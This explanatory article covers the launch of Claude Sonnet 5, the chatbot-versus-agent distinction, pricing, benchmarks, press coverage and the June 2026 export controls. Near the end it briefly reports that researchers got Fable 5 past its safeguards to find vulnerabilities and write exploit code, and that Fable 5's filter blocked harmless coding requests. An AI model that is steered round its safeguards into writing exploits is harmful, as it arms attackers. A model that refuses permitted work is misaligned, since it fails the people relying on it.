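# Claude Sonnet 5 and the shift from chatbots to AI agents

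## What was released, and what separates an agent from a chatbot

Claude Sonnet 5 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. The American company Anthropic released it on 30 June 2026 as a mid-range model in both size and price. Several news outlets took the launch as a sign that AI developers had begun to compete more on agents, which carry out tasks, than on chatbots, which answer questions. How accurate that interpretation is depends partly on how the two terms are defined, and the distinction between them is fairly loose.

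Anthropic released the model to most of its users at once, making it the default on the Free plan and on Pro, the entry-level subscription. Customers on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans could choose it too, and developers could build on it through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. Someone asking the free Claude app about a recipe therefore got an answer from the same model that Anthropic was offering to businesses for autonomous work.

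Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 5 "the most agentic Sonnet model yet". The company wrote that the model could make plans, use browsers and terminals (windows for typing commands to a computer), and run on its own at a level that had required larger and more expensive models a few months earlier. Customers with early access reported that it finished complex tasks where previous Sonnets stopped short, and that it checked its own output without being asked. Anthropic chose which customer reports to publish, however, and "agentic" has no standard unit of measurement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on ability and safety tests released with the model, is more measured. In it, the company promises "near-Opus intelligence at Sonnet pricing", Opus being the next larger kind of Claude, but concedes that Sonnet 5 trails the larger models in almost all cases.

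### A refund, answered and carried out

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked, and asks for the money back.

A chatbot is an AI system that people use by exchanging messages, and all it produces is an answer. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot about damaged goods, it replies that the shop refunds them within thirty days and links to the claim form. This saves the customer from searching the shop's terms and conditions, but people still do the rest. The customer fills in the form, an employee checks it against the order, and someone sends the money.

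An agent is an AI system that gets a goal, plans steps, acts through software tools and continues until it judges the task done. A language model such as Sonnet 5 outputs only text, so it cannot open a database or move money by itself. Instead, it makes tool calls, which are requests to run something outside the model, such as a web search or a terminal command. Programmers give the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and inputs. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the request and returns the result as text.

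In the kettle example, the first tool call looks up the order and returns a record of one kettle, priced at £40 and delivered nine days ago. The second opens the refund policy, which covers damage for thirty days. The third instructs the payment system to return £40, and the fourth sends the customer a confirmation. The model then writes a short closing message and stops. That message only reports the work, whose product is the £40 in the customer's account.

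*Claude Sonnet 5* (Gonzales, 2026), a guide for IT managers on the news site TechRepublic, makes the same distinction: chatbots take questions one prompt at a time, while agents complete multi-step tasks with little supervision. The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. If the chatbot misstates the policy, the customer may be annoyed, but an employee can still catch the mistake before the shop pays, whereas an agent that misreads the policy has already made the payment.

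### Why the difference is one of degree

The chatbot and the agent in the kettle story could be the same model. The shop could let it look up orders but not touch payments. It could have the model prepare each refund for an employee to approve, or let it pay sums under £50 on its own and pass the rest to a person. As the shop let the model do more, most people would at some point start calling it an agent rather than a chatbot, though not all at the same point. The arrangements differ in which tools the model has and how far it may go before a person checks.

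Anthropic's products provide examples from the middle of the range. Its *Release notes* include a November 2025 browser extension feature that lets the user approve a plan once, after which Claude carries it out without asking again. By September 2026, Anthropic was removing the choice between modes. According to an entry for the 16th, users can ask a quick question or hand over a bigger task, such as a report or a spreadsheet, in the same conversation.

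The company's advice to developers supports this. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer blog, recommends the same model, Sonnet 5's successor, for live chat and for agent tasks that run repeatedly, such as drafting or review. The suggested effort levels, which set how much the model reasons and works before it stops, also overlap between the two uses.

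A good chatbot doesn't always make a good agent, because small error rates add up over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a four-step refund about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) but a twenty-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figures are 96% and 82%. That improvement would be hardly noticeable to someone asking single questions, but it more than doubles the success rate on twenty-step tasks. Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, so these estimates are too pessimistic. Still, uncorrected errors do more damage in long tasks, which is why the testers' remark about Sonnet 5 checking its own output mattered more than it would have for a model that only chats.

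### Tokens and benchmarks

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Anthropic charges for Sonnet 5 by the token, at $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes. A model's context is all the text in front of it at a given point, including instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls, and each model has a limit on how long its context can be. Anthropic launched the previous Sonnet, version 4.6, with a trial limit of one million tokens, which it said was enough to hold dozens of research papers.

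Agents use many more tokens than chatbots, as Gonzales noted, because they plan, check results and call their tools repeatedly. In the kettle case, the chatbot reads a complaint and the policy and writes a few sentences. The agent also reads the order record and the payment system's reply, and its context grows with each call.

The evidence that one model is a better agent than another comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For a chatbot the tasks can be questions with known answers, but an agent also needs an environment to act in. OSWorld, which Anthropic describes as the standard benchmark for computer use, consists of hundreds of tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice on a simulated computer. The model sees the screen and uses a virtual mouse and keyboard, as a person would, with no special connection to the programs.

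A score on such a test depends on the set-up as well as the model. OSWorld's tasks and grading changed in July 2025 with the release of an upgraded version, OSWorld-Verified, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable. On the day Sonnet 5 launched, Anthropic published a chart of its results on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, then replaced it within hours because the figures came from a simpler method than the company's usual one and understated the model's performance. The usual method let the model use up to ten million tokens, with older context condensed along the way. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Sonnet 5 itself, as is normal for a new model, so the company chose the set-up for those tests.

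### The tiers, and one model with two names

Anthropic sells its models in tiers that differ in size and price. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, followed by Sonnet, Opus, and the Mythos class. The number after the name marks the model's generation and does not rank models across tiers. Sonnet 5, for example, is newer than Opus 4.8 but less capable.

In the top class, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 is for general use. When a query touches certain topics, such as cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this would happen in under 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes for harmless requests. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted in some areas, and at launch it was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.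 Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Fable 5 as the first model of its class open to ordinary customers, released less than three months after Anthropic had said that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a release.

Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, the day after it released Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 was then the most advanced Claude that was widely available, as Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* pointed out. So when Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Sonnet 5 came close to Opus 4.8, it was comparing the new model with the best one most customers could use that day, not the best it had built.

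### From Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.5

The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February | Anthropic releases Sonnet 4.6, the predecessor and the earlier default on the Free and Pro plans |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for general use, Mythos 5 for a small group |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent and cancels a rise due on 1 September |
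| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 |

The August change is easy to miss because launch-day articles, including Gonzales's, still list the higher price as starting in September.

Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 as its most agentic Sonnet and released its successor, Sonnet 5.5, ninety days later. The new model costs the same per token, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Rolls Out Second Claude 5.5 Model As It Builds Toward IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes it as over 30% faster and up to 30% cheaper per task, since it typically needs far fewer tokens for the same work. The announcement also reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that write and run code, while Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%. One benchmark can't measure the whole difference between the models, and Anthropic had tested Sonnet 5 on an earlier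 edition, 2.1, when it launched.

Claude Sonnet 5 also lost its most visible position when Sonnet 5.5 took over the free version of Claude, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog on the day of the release (Willison, 2026, *Claude Sonnet 5.5*).

Anthropic's register of supported models, *Model deprecations*, still lists Sonnet 5 as "active", meaning that the company fully supports and recommends it, with retirement no sooner than 30 June 2027. The register includes a change from 23 November 2026, and the latest Sonnet it lists is 5.5. Some developers have a practical reason to stay with Sonnet 5, because code written for it can break on its successor in five ways described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. For new work, the company points developers to other models. Osmani's account of the range in November lists Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, plus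 Mythos 5.2 for users who pass a verification programme, but not Sonnet 5.

In the same guide, Osmani gives the Sonnet tier a narrower role than the June launch might suggest. He recommends Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined, recurring agent tasks. He would start most work on Opus 5.5, including tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, and move up to Fable 5.2 for long unsupervised runs.

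## How the press read the launch

Journalists who covered the release largely agreed on the facts, most of which came from Anthropic's announcement, but they disagreed about which trend it represented. Some thought AI developers had begun competing to finish jobs rather than to give the best answers. Others thought agents had reached ordinary people, and a larger group wrote mainly about money. Many articles combined these claims, although each needs different evidence. The first requires comparing several developers, and the second depends on what ordinary people do with the software. Evidence of price competition should appear in the prices developers charge.

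### Competing to finish the job

Graham Barlow, who edits AI coverage at the consumer technology site TechRadar, put the case most boldly in *Claude Sonnet 5 is here, and the 'most agentic Sonnet model yet'*. He argued that chatbots now compete less on sounding smart in conversation and more on planning, browsing, coding and completing work with little help. In his view, the assistant that can take a messy task, keep track of the plan and get something useful done will win the next stage of the contest, rather than the one with the neatest answer.

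As evidence, Barlow cited Anthropic's description of the model and one benchmark result the company had published. The only evidence from outside Anthropic was one sentence on the recent release of Gemini Spark, a Google assistant meant to work around the clock.

That is thin evidence, but repeating Anthropic's claims is less of a problem here than it might seem. A company's publicity is fairly good evidence of what it wants customers to judge its product on, even if it is poor evidence of how well the product works. By leading with "most agentic", Anthropic chose to have the model compared on its ability to act as an agent. Barlow still needed to show that other developers were doing the same, and that they had previously emphasized something else.

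OODA Loop's news brief *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5 as a cheaper way to run agents* noted that OpenAI and Google had described their own recent models in much the same way. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol the week before as its most agentic model, and Google had presented Gemini 3.5 Flash in May as a move away from the conversational chatbot. Digital Trends' *Claude’s Sonnet 5 is built to do more on its own* (2026) used the same two models, in the same order, to argue that Sonnet 5 followed a pattern set by rivals. Because the two articles use the same examples, they count as one piece of evidence. It is still better evidence than Barlow's, since it covers what Anthropic's main competitors were advertising.

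The brief also describes agentic ability as "table stakes", the minimum needed to compete. This fits poorly with Barlow's reading. If every serious developer already sells agents, selling them gives no developer an advantage, and they must compete on something else, such as reliability or price.

The timing is also doubtful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) traces the start of the agentic era, for many developers, to Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, released in 2024 and early 2025. By that account, programmers had been giving Sonnet models tools for more than a year before the launch that Barlow took as the sign of a shift. The change could still have been new to readers of a consumer site, but that would be a change in who uses agents rather than in what developers compete on.

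Axios made a narrower claim, that Anthropic, like OpenAI, was betting that its business users would soon chat less with AI and delegate more work to agents. This is easier to defend because it covers only business users and can be true even if the bet fails. In support, Axios cited data that OpenAI had released with three universities, which showed that people who aren't developers were the fastest-growing group of users of Codex, OpenAI's agentic work tool. The data come from outside Anthropic, but OpenAI also sells agents, and the fastest-growing group may still be small.

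The most sweeping version appeared on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, in Li Dan's *Anthropic出性价比王牌Claude Sonnet 5* (roughly, "Anthropic plays its value-for-money ace, Claude Sonnet 5"). Li wrote that competition was turning rapidly to agents, and that companies buying AI would care less about a model's "IQ" and more about whether it could complete real work. Li even described Claude as moving towards a "digital employee" that could do staff members' work for them. Li credits these views to unnamed analysts, media and industry insiders, so readers can't tell whether the views are independent of the coverage already described.

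A journalist could report the announcement without describing a shift from chatbots to agents. Writing for the business technology site SiliconANGLE, Deutscher (2026) worked from the same announcement as Barlow but treated the model's greater autonomy as the normal improvement of a midrange model. *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5 AI model with coding, safety upgrades* also listed the risks that come with more autonomy and added that OpenAI's midrange model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had done slightly better on one of the coding tests.

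### A trip to Bath and a household budget

Barlow also tried the model himself, in TechRadar's *I tried Claude Sonnet 5 with prompts that ask it to finish*. Sonnet 5 hadn't felt dramatically different to him from ChatGPT or Google's Gemini when he asked it ordinary questions, but he expected the difference to show when he asked for completed work. So he gave the same two household jobs to Sonnet 5 at its default medium effort and to ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, also at medium.

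Barlow first asked the model to plan a weekend in Bath, in the west of England, for himself, his wife and two teenagers. The plan had to cover travel, lunch, one activity, estimated costs and what still needed booking. He began his prompt, which was well over a hundred words long, by saying he wanted to see whether the model could act more like an agent than a chatbot. He told it to draft a brief plan, then sort the task into parts it could complete at once, parts that needed tools or information it lacked, and parts that needed human judgment. He then wanted it to do as much as it could without stopping at the first obvious answer, and to finish by listing what it had completed, what a person still had to do, its assumptions, a checklist for verifying the result, and the next best step.

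The second prompt was thirteen words long and asked for a simple household budget tracker, as a spreadsheet or small tool. After seeing the results, Barlow asked each model to make its spreadsheet more like the other's.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bath: travel | Assumed the family would drive | Assumed they would take the train |
| Bath: activity | The Roman Baths | The Roman Baths |
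| Bath: presentation | An interactive map, and a weather graphic once it knew the day | No map or other visual elements |
| Bath: booking | Could not book anything | Could not book anything |
| Budget: first version | Actual spending only, with a pie chart | Spending against a budget, with a bar chart |
| Budget: after revision | Added a budget and bar charts at the first request | Produced a pie chart, after some trouble fitting budget and spending into one |
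| Budget: delivery | Excel file, with a button to send it to Google Drive | Excel file |

The models suggested different places for lunch, and Barlow found the core information from both solid. Both also adapted when he changed the day or the transport, or added the children's ages. Each found that the older teenager, a university student, could enter the Roman Baths free. Barlow considered this part of the test the most meaningful because the models had to revise a plan instead of producing one answer.

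He gave Claude the Bath task too and could not say whether Claude or ChatGPT handled the budget better. Overall, he felt Claude was "more naturally organized around the idea of completing work". ChatGPT's trip plan read like a finished report, while Claude's seemed open to more details. He wrote that ChatGPT was close behind and in some ways just as effective. With both models, he still had to check the details, make the decisions and do the booking himself.

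These results fit Barlow's theory less well than he suggests. He expected finished work to reveal differences that ordinary questions don't, but he found similar results with different presentation on one task and no clear difference on the other. If anything, that supports the view that agentic ability had become the minimum needed to compete, since systems from two leading developers could do this kind of work about equally well.

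The details that decided the Bath task in Claude's favour are also doubtful evidence about Sonnet 5. Barlow liked the map and the weather graphic, and a button for Google Drive helped Claude on the budget. These features depend on the harness at least as much as on the model. Sonnet 4.6 might have produced the same map in the same app, but Barlow didn't run it, so his test can't show what Sonnet 5 added. He also praised Claude's list of completed work, assumptions and next steps, but his prompt had asked for every item on it.

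Two tasks are too few to rank the models. Barlow describes one attempt at each, resulting in a win and a draw, but a language model can produce a different plan each time it runs. He also knew which model had written each plan, which could have biased his judgment. If Claude did the better job on 60% of such tasks, it would win both of two tasks only 36% of the time (0.6²) and lose both 16% of the time (0.4²). It would take about 200 tasks to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even match by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference).

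The test is more useful as evidence of what is possible, though, because a single case can show that. Someone who wasn't programming opened a consumer app, described two chores, and got back a usable itinerary and a working spreadsheet. The spreadsheet is the better example of an agent's work, because the file was what Barlow wanted. The Bath plan took a few seconds but left tickets and a restaurant table unbooked, so it was closer to a very good answer than a completed task.

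The failure to book probably had more to do with the apps than the models. A model can't buy train tickets or reserve a table without a tool for doing so, however well it plans. But the reason made no difference to Barlow's family, and he concluded that the assistants were still far less autonomous than a human assistant.

### Agents for ordinary users

The financial news site Benzinga ran Caroline Ryan's report under a headline about agentic AI going mainstream. Axios opened by saying that Anthropic meant to bring agentic abilities to "everyday users", and TechRadar pointed out that a model aimed at professionals was going to free users.

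This reading is based on Anthropic's decision to make Sonnet 5 the default on its free plan. Nearly every outlet reported the change, and Quartz put it in its opening lines. The information came from Anthropic, but anyone with a free account could check it.

However, availability is weak evidence of use. Someone who asked Claude for a recipe on 29 June and again on 1 July had switched to a more agentic model but hadn't used it as an agent. To show that agents had gone mainstream, a journalist would need to know how many ordinary users hand over whole tasks and how often the model completes them. Axios's figures on Codex come closest, but they describe a rival's work tool. Their count of non-developers also doesn't measure use by the general public, since it would include business customers such as an accountant who uses Codex at a large firm.

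The phrase "everyday users" may come partly from a gradual change in wording. Anthropic summed up Sonnet 5 as a model "for coding and everyday professional work". Axios shortened this to "everyday work" in its headline, then wrote "everyday users" in the first sentence of the article. Anthropic's summary covered only professional work, which is much narrower than the daily life of anyone with a phone.

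The best independent evidence on this point is Barlow's trial, though he presented it as evidence for something else. It suggests that a person with no interest in code could get more than an answer out of the free default model. His thirteen-word budget request produced a finished file, as did his Bath prompt, which included instructions on dividing up the work that few people would probably write. The test also found that people couldn't yet hand over the jobs they would most like to, such as booking the trip.

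*Anthropic Intros Lower-Cost Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), in the education technology trade magazine THE Journal, described the spread of agents in more modest terms. It presented the launch as part of a race among developers to build autonomous, multi-step work into their mid-priced models instead of reserving it for premium ones. This doesn't imply that the public had changed its habits, only that customers could buy an agent for less, which most of the coverage emphasized.

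### Price as the new contest

Digital Trends wrote that every major AI developer was racing to prove its models could work with little supervision, and that price was emerging as "the next battleground". The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper way to run agents* (2026) also focused on price, and credited the phrase in its headline to the technology site TechCrunch. Li went furthest, announcing an "agent price war".

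The Next Web gave the fullest argument. It said companies had rushed to deploy agents and then balked at their token bills, and that Sonnet 5 addressed this complaint by coming close to Opus 4.8 for less than half the price. The article also suggested that Anthropic had motives besides helping customers, since it was competing with rivals for developers and preparing to sell shares to the public, when investors would look at its revenue growth and reach. It concluded that the question for most developers was now whether they could afford to run the model all day, and no longer whether it was clever enough.

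The outlets did more of their own work on price, partly because price lists are public and easy to compare. The Next Web compared Sonnet 5's launch prices with those of Opus 4.8, which were two and a half times as high, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Digital Trends found that Sonnet 5 was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but more expensive than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

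These comparisons show that Sonnet 5 was fairly cheap on 30 June, but identifying a price war would take several months of evidence that companies were cutting prices in response to each other. On launch day the evidence pointed slightly against one, since Anthropic had announced that it would raise the price by half in September. After Anthropic cancelled the increase in August, the journalists' price-war interpretation looked more plausible than it had at launch.

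Sonnet 5's low price was partly offset by its new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, though not everyone noticed. The same text can now produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The Next Web explained that Anthropic had set the introductory price to make the switch from Sonnet 4.6 roughly cost-neutral. Customers moving down from Opus could therefore expect to save money, while those already on Sonnet could expect a better model for about the same bill. PYMNTS, a news site on the payments industry, ran the headline *Anthropic Cuts AI Agent Costs With Claude Sonnet 5 Rollout* (2026), which fits only the customers moving from Opus.

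Engadget's *Anthropic's new Sonnet 5 model is better at the tasks* wrongly described the new tokenizer as more efficient for heavy users of agents, when the change can increase the number of tokens they pay for. It also listed Opus 4.8's input price as $4 per million tokens, a dollar too low. Its broader point, that agents cause much of the overspending on tokens, was sound.

Much of the coverage relied on a single sentence in which Anthropic claimed that Sonnet 5 could do on its own what had recently taken a larger model. TechRadar, Quartz, OODA Loop and THE Journal attributed the claim to Anthropic, while PYMNTS, The Next Web and Digital Trends stated it as fact. The seven articles do not independently confirm the claim, because they all took it from Anthropic, which was selling the model. The Next Web was more careful about the testers' praise, warning that the reports came from launch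 material and that independent testing would show how well the model really performed.

Some of the independent evidence that customers cared about cost came before the launch. On 2 June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described "sticker shock" over AI among American companies. It cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which put their cost savings from AI below 10%. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Axios' article on the Sonnet 5 launch added that cost had led some companies and developers to switch to cheaper Chinese models.

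The press continued to cover price after June. When Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between* (2026) focused its headline on the choice between cost and capability. Fortune also reported that business customers had criticised Fable 5 for using so many tokens that it exhausted their budgets or ran up large bills. The concern therefore extended beyond a mid-priced model, and customers shared it with journalists. This makes price the best supported of the readings, at least as an account of what worried buyers.

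It is less certain that the worry favoured cheaper models. Rolfes (2026) argued nearly the opposite in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a research note for PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. Rolfes compared models by the cost of finishing a job to a fixed standard, not by the price of a token. Opus 4.8 was the best value on that measure. It completed a representative business task for agents for about $2.56, even though its price per token was near the top of the market. Sonnet 5 had been on sale at its introductory price for almost three weeks when Rolfes published the note on 20 July.

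## Why Anthropic put agent use in a mid-tier model

Rolfes calculated that Opus 4.8 finished jobs at better value, so it isn't obvious why Anthropic centered a launch about agents on a smaller model. The most direct answer is in Anthropic's *Production-Grade Agents on Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), an invitation to a July webinar with two customers, the code editor company Zed and the database company ClickHouse. It presents Sonnet 5 as cheap enough to run throughout a product, so that customers don't have to save their best model for the hardest requests.

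Running agents on a mid-tier model makes sense for some customers. A shop that runs an agent on every support message will mostly get easy ones, such as a complaint about a cracked kettle, and a smaller model may handle those as well as Opus does. But the same argument applied to every earlier Sonnet, so it doesn't explain why agents became the main theme in June 2026.

### A line that once led the range

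*Vibe Check* (2026), a review by staff at Every, a subscription publication that also makes software, calls Sonnet Anthropic's "Goldilocks model" because it is smart enough for complex work but cheap and quick enough for daily use. For a while, this mid-tier model was also Anthropic's best agent.

In October 2024, Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the version it now calls 3.6) and released a public test of computer use on the same day. The Opus tier had fallen behind by then, and even the new Haiku matched the largest existing Claude on many tests, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). In February 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 with a preview of Claude Code, a tool for programmers that runs in a terminal. Willison (2025) thought this combination made a very powerful coding agent because the model could change files,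 run the tests and try again.

Anthropic credits these models with starting the agentic era for many developers. The claim is flattering to Anthropic, but the release dates support it for the company's own products, since both tools arrived alongside a Sonnet. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* still described a Sonnet as the strongest model for building complex agents. The company had seen it stay focused on multi-step tasks for more than 30 hours. Anthropic also released the Agent SDK, the software underneath Claude Code, so that other developers could build agents on it.

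Opus overtook Sonnet two months later. On OSWorld-Verified, the computer-use test, Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% and Opus 4.5, released in November, scored 66.3%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic promises ‘Opus-level’ reasoning with new Claude Sonnet 4.6 model*. Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.5% in February 2026, 0.2 points behind Opus 4.6, which was released twelve days earlier. It beat Opus 4.6 on a test of office tasks and another of financial analysis. Anthropic still recommended Opus for work that needed the deepest reasoning, such as reorganising a large body of code or coordinating several agents.

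On these tests, the gap Anthropic wanted Sonnet 5 to narrow had existed for only a few months. Between February and the end of June, the company released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but no new Sonnet. Agent use had started in the middle tier, and Sonnet 5's launch in June brought that tier closer to the models that had moved ahead of it.

### Three launches with similar promises

Anthropic had offered agents at a mid-tier price twice in the previous nine months. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* said that a Sonnet could now do work that would previously have needed an Opus-class model, which is very similar to the sentence that much of the June coverage relied on.

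| | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Sonnet 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Best coding model in the world, and strongest for complex agents | Most capable Sonnet yet | Most agentic Sonnet yet |
| Against Opus | Experts found much better specialist knowledge than in Opus 4.1 | Approaches Opus-level intelligence | Performs close to Opus 4.8 |
| Long tasks | Over 30 hours of sustained focus | More consistent follow-through on multi-step tasks | Finishes complex tasks where earlier Sonnets stopped short |
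| Checking its work | One customer said it excelled at testing its own code | Users reported fewer false claims of success | Testers said it checked its output without being asked |

Journalists had also noticed this theme in earlier Sonnet models. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) included the company's claim that the model could write software and handle business tasks on its own. ITPro described Sonnet 4.6 as a model explicitly intended to power agents and priced low enough for businesses to use it that way.

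Anthropic's claims became more modest over the three launches. It compared Sonnet 4.5 with every model in the world, but called Sonnet 5 the most agentic only among Sonnets. By June it was selling two more capable tiers, so it could hardly call Sonnet its best agent.

Anthropic had already put agent use in a mid-tier model before Sonnet 5. With Sonnet 5, it moved "agentic" from one strength among several to the first line of the announcement and cut the price per token by a third, although the new tokenizer offset much of the saving.

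### What the default gave people

When Anthropic launched Sonnet 5, it raised usage limits in four products that differ considerably in how much they let the model act.

Chat is an ordinary conversation that the user steers one message at a time. Claude can search the web, create files and use connectors, which link it to outside services such as Microsoft 365.

Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* explains that Cowork is for handing over a whole job. The user describes the result they want and comes back later to finished files. For example, a user could ask for an expenses spreadsheet, and Cowork would read the receipts in a folder on their computer and save the spreadsheet in the same folder. It can also open websites where the user is already logged in, operate desktop programs, work on several parts of a job at once and repeat a job on a schedule. It asks for approval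 before consequential actions, such as sending an email or changing a file outside the working folder. At the end of June it still ran only in the desktop app, and the computer had to stay awake. Anthropic began extending it to the web and phones a week later.

Cowork uses the same underlying software as Claude Code, which does this kind of work on programs instead of documents. Sonnet 5 became Claude Code's default model on Pro and on some Team and Enterprise subscriptions, according to Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026). In the same week, Anthropic took its Chrome browser extension out of preview. Claude Code could use it to test a website it had just built by clicking through the site and filling in the forms.

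The fourth product, the Claude Platform, is where developers buy access to the model and add their own tools. The shop in the refund example would build its agent there. Developers could also get Sonnet 5 from other sellers on launch day. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), advertised it specifically for agents, promising precise tool calls and recovery from errors.

Free users got the new model in Chat, but not in Cowork or Claude Code. Engadget's *Claude AI*, a guide from shortly before the launch, listed both as subscription products. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork into ordinary conversations, starting with the Pro and Max plans (Anthropic, 2026). In November, Anthropic's plan comparison still showed that free accounts didn't include Claude Code, the Chrome extension or a way to hand off or schedule tasks.

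Someone on the free plan could ask Sonnet 5 to research a question or make a spreadsheet and get a file back, but couldn't give it a folder and leave it to work. The February launch of Sonnet 4.6 arguably did more to bring agents to free users, because Anthropic also gave them file creation, connectors and skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of work. In June, Anthropic mainly changed the model behind those features.

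Free users could also run out of messages quickly. Anthropic doesn't publish exact limits, but Engadget estimated 15 to 40 messages every five hours, with fewer for complex requests or large attachments. Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage* says the number also varies with demand. Long agent tasks use up this allowance fastest.

It is hard to tell how much the higher limits helped. Anthropic gave no figures, and said it had raised the limits because higher effort levels use more tokens, so part of the increase only covered the extra tokens used on each request. It had been more generous and more specific with Cowork. In a promotion from 5 June to 5 August, Anthropic (2026) doubled the amount that Pro, Max and Team subscribers could use in five hours, but kept their weekly limits the same. Free users weren't eligible.

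This suggests that Anthropic wanted the heaviest agent use to come from paying customers. Engadget points out that an AI company's most enthusiastic users can cost it thousands of dollars in processing without usage limits. A mid-tier model is presumably also cheaper to give away than Opus, though Anthropic didn't offer that as a reason for making Sonnet 5 the free default.

### The restrictions of June 2026

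The launch came during an unusual month for Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop it from giving foreigners access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Export controls normally restrict what companies can send abroad, but this order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order didn't affect its other models.

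The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, could also write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, including some from competitors, which makes the claim easier to check.

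On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, the day Sonnet 5 came out, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they had to pay for it with usage credits. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

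Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The preview included around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

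After more testing, OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official objected, saying that companies decide when to release their models and don't need permission. That may be true of OpenAI, which had agreed to a request, but Anthropic had received a legal order.

### Whether the restrictions made Sonnet 5 more useful

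The export controls may have given Anthropic a reason to release or promote Sonnet 5, though this is an inference from the timing. Anthropic hasn't given them as a reason, and the launch announcement doesn't mention them. If the government could suddenly take away a company's best models, a capable model that worried officials less would be worth more to the company and its customers. A business that built an agent on Fable 5 when it came out had to find a replacement within three days.

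Some evidence supports it. Axios reported that Anthropic's talks with the administration included the release of Sonnet 5. The company also drew attention to the model's weakness at cybersecurity tasks, which a seller wouldn't usually advertise, and said it hadn't deliberately trained the model on such tasks.

Anthropic judged the risk from Sonnet 5 to be low, so it gave the model lighter safeguards than Fable 5, whose safeguards block a much wider range of cybersecurity requests. Fable 5 also came back with a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When a request is blocked, a person in a chat can rephrase it, but an agent working alone may have to continue with Opus 4.8's answer instead of Fable 5's. Some programmers may therefore have preferred a weaker model that blocked fewer of their requests.

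Jack Cheng, one of Every's reviewers, enjoyed using Sonnet 5 to polish the look of software, but struggled to see a use for it once Fable 5 was back. He thought he might return to Sonnet 5 the following week, when Fable 5 was due to leave his subscription.

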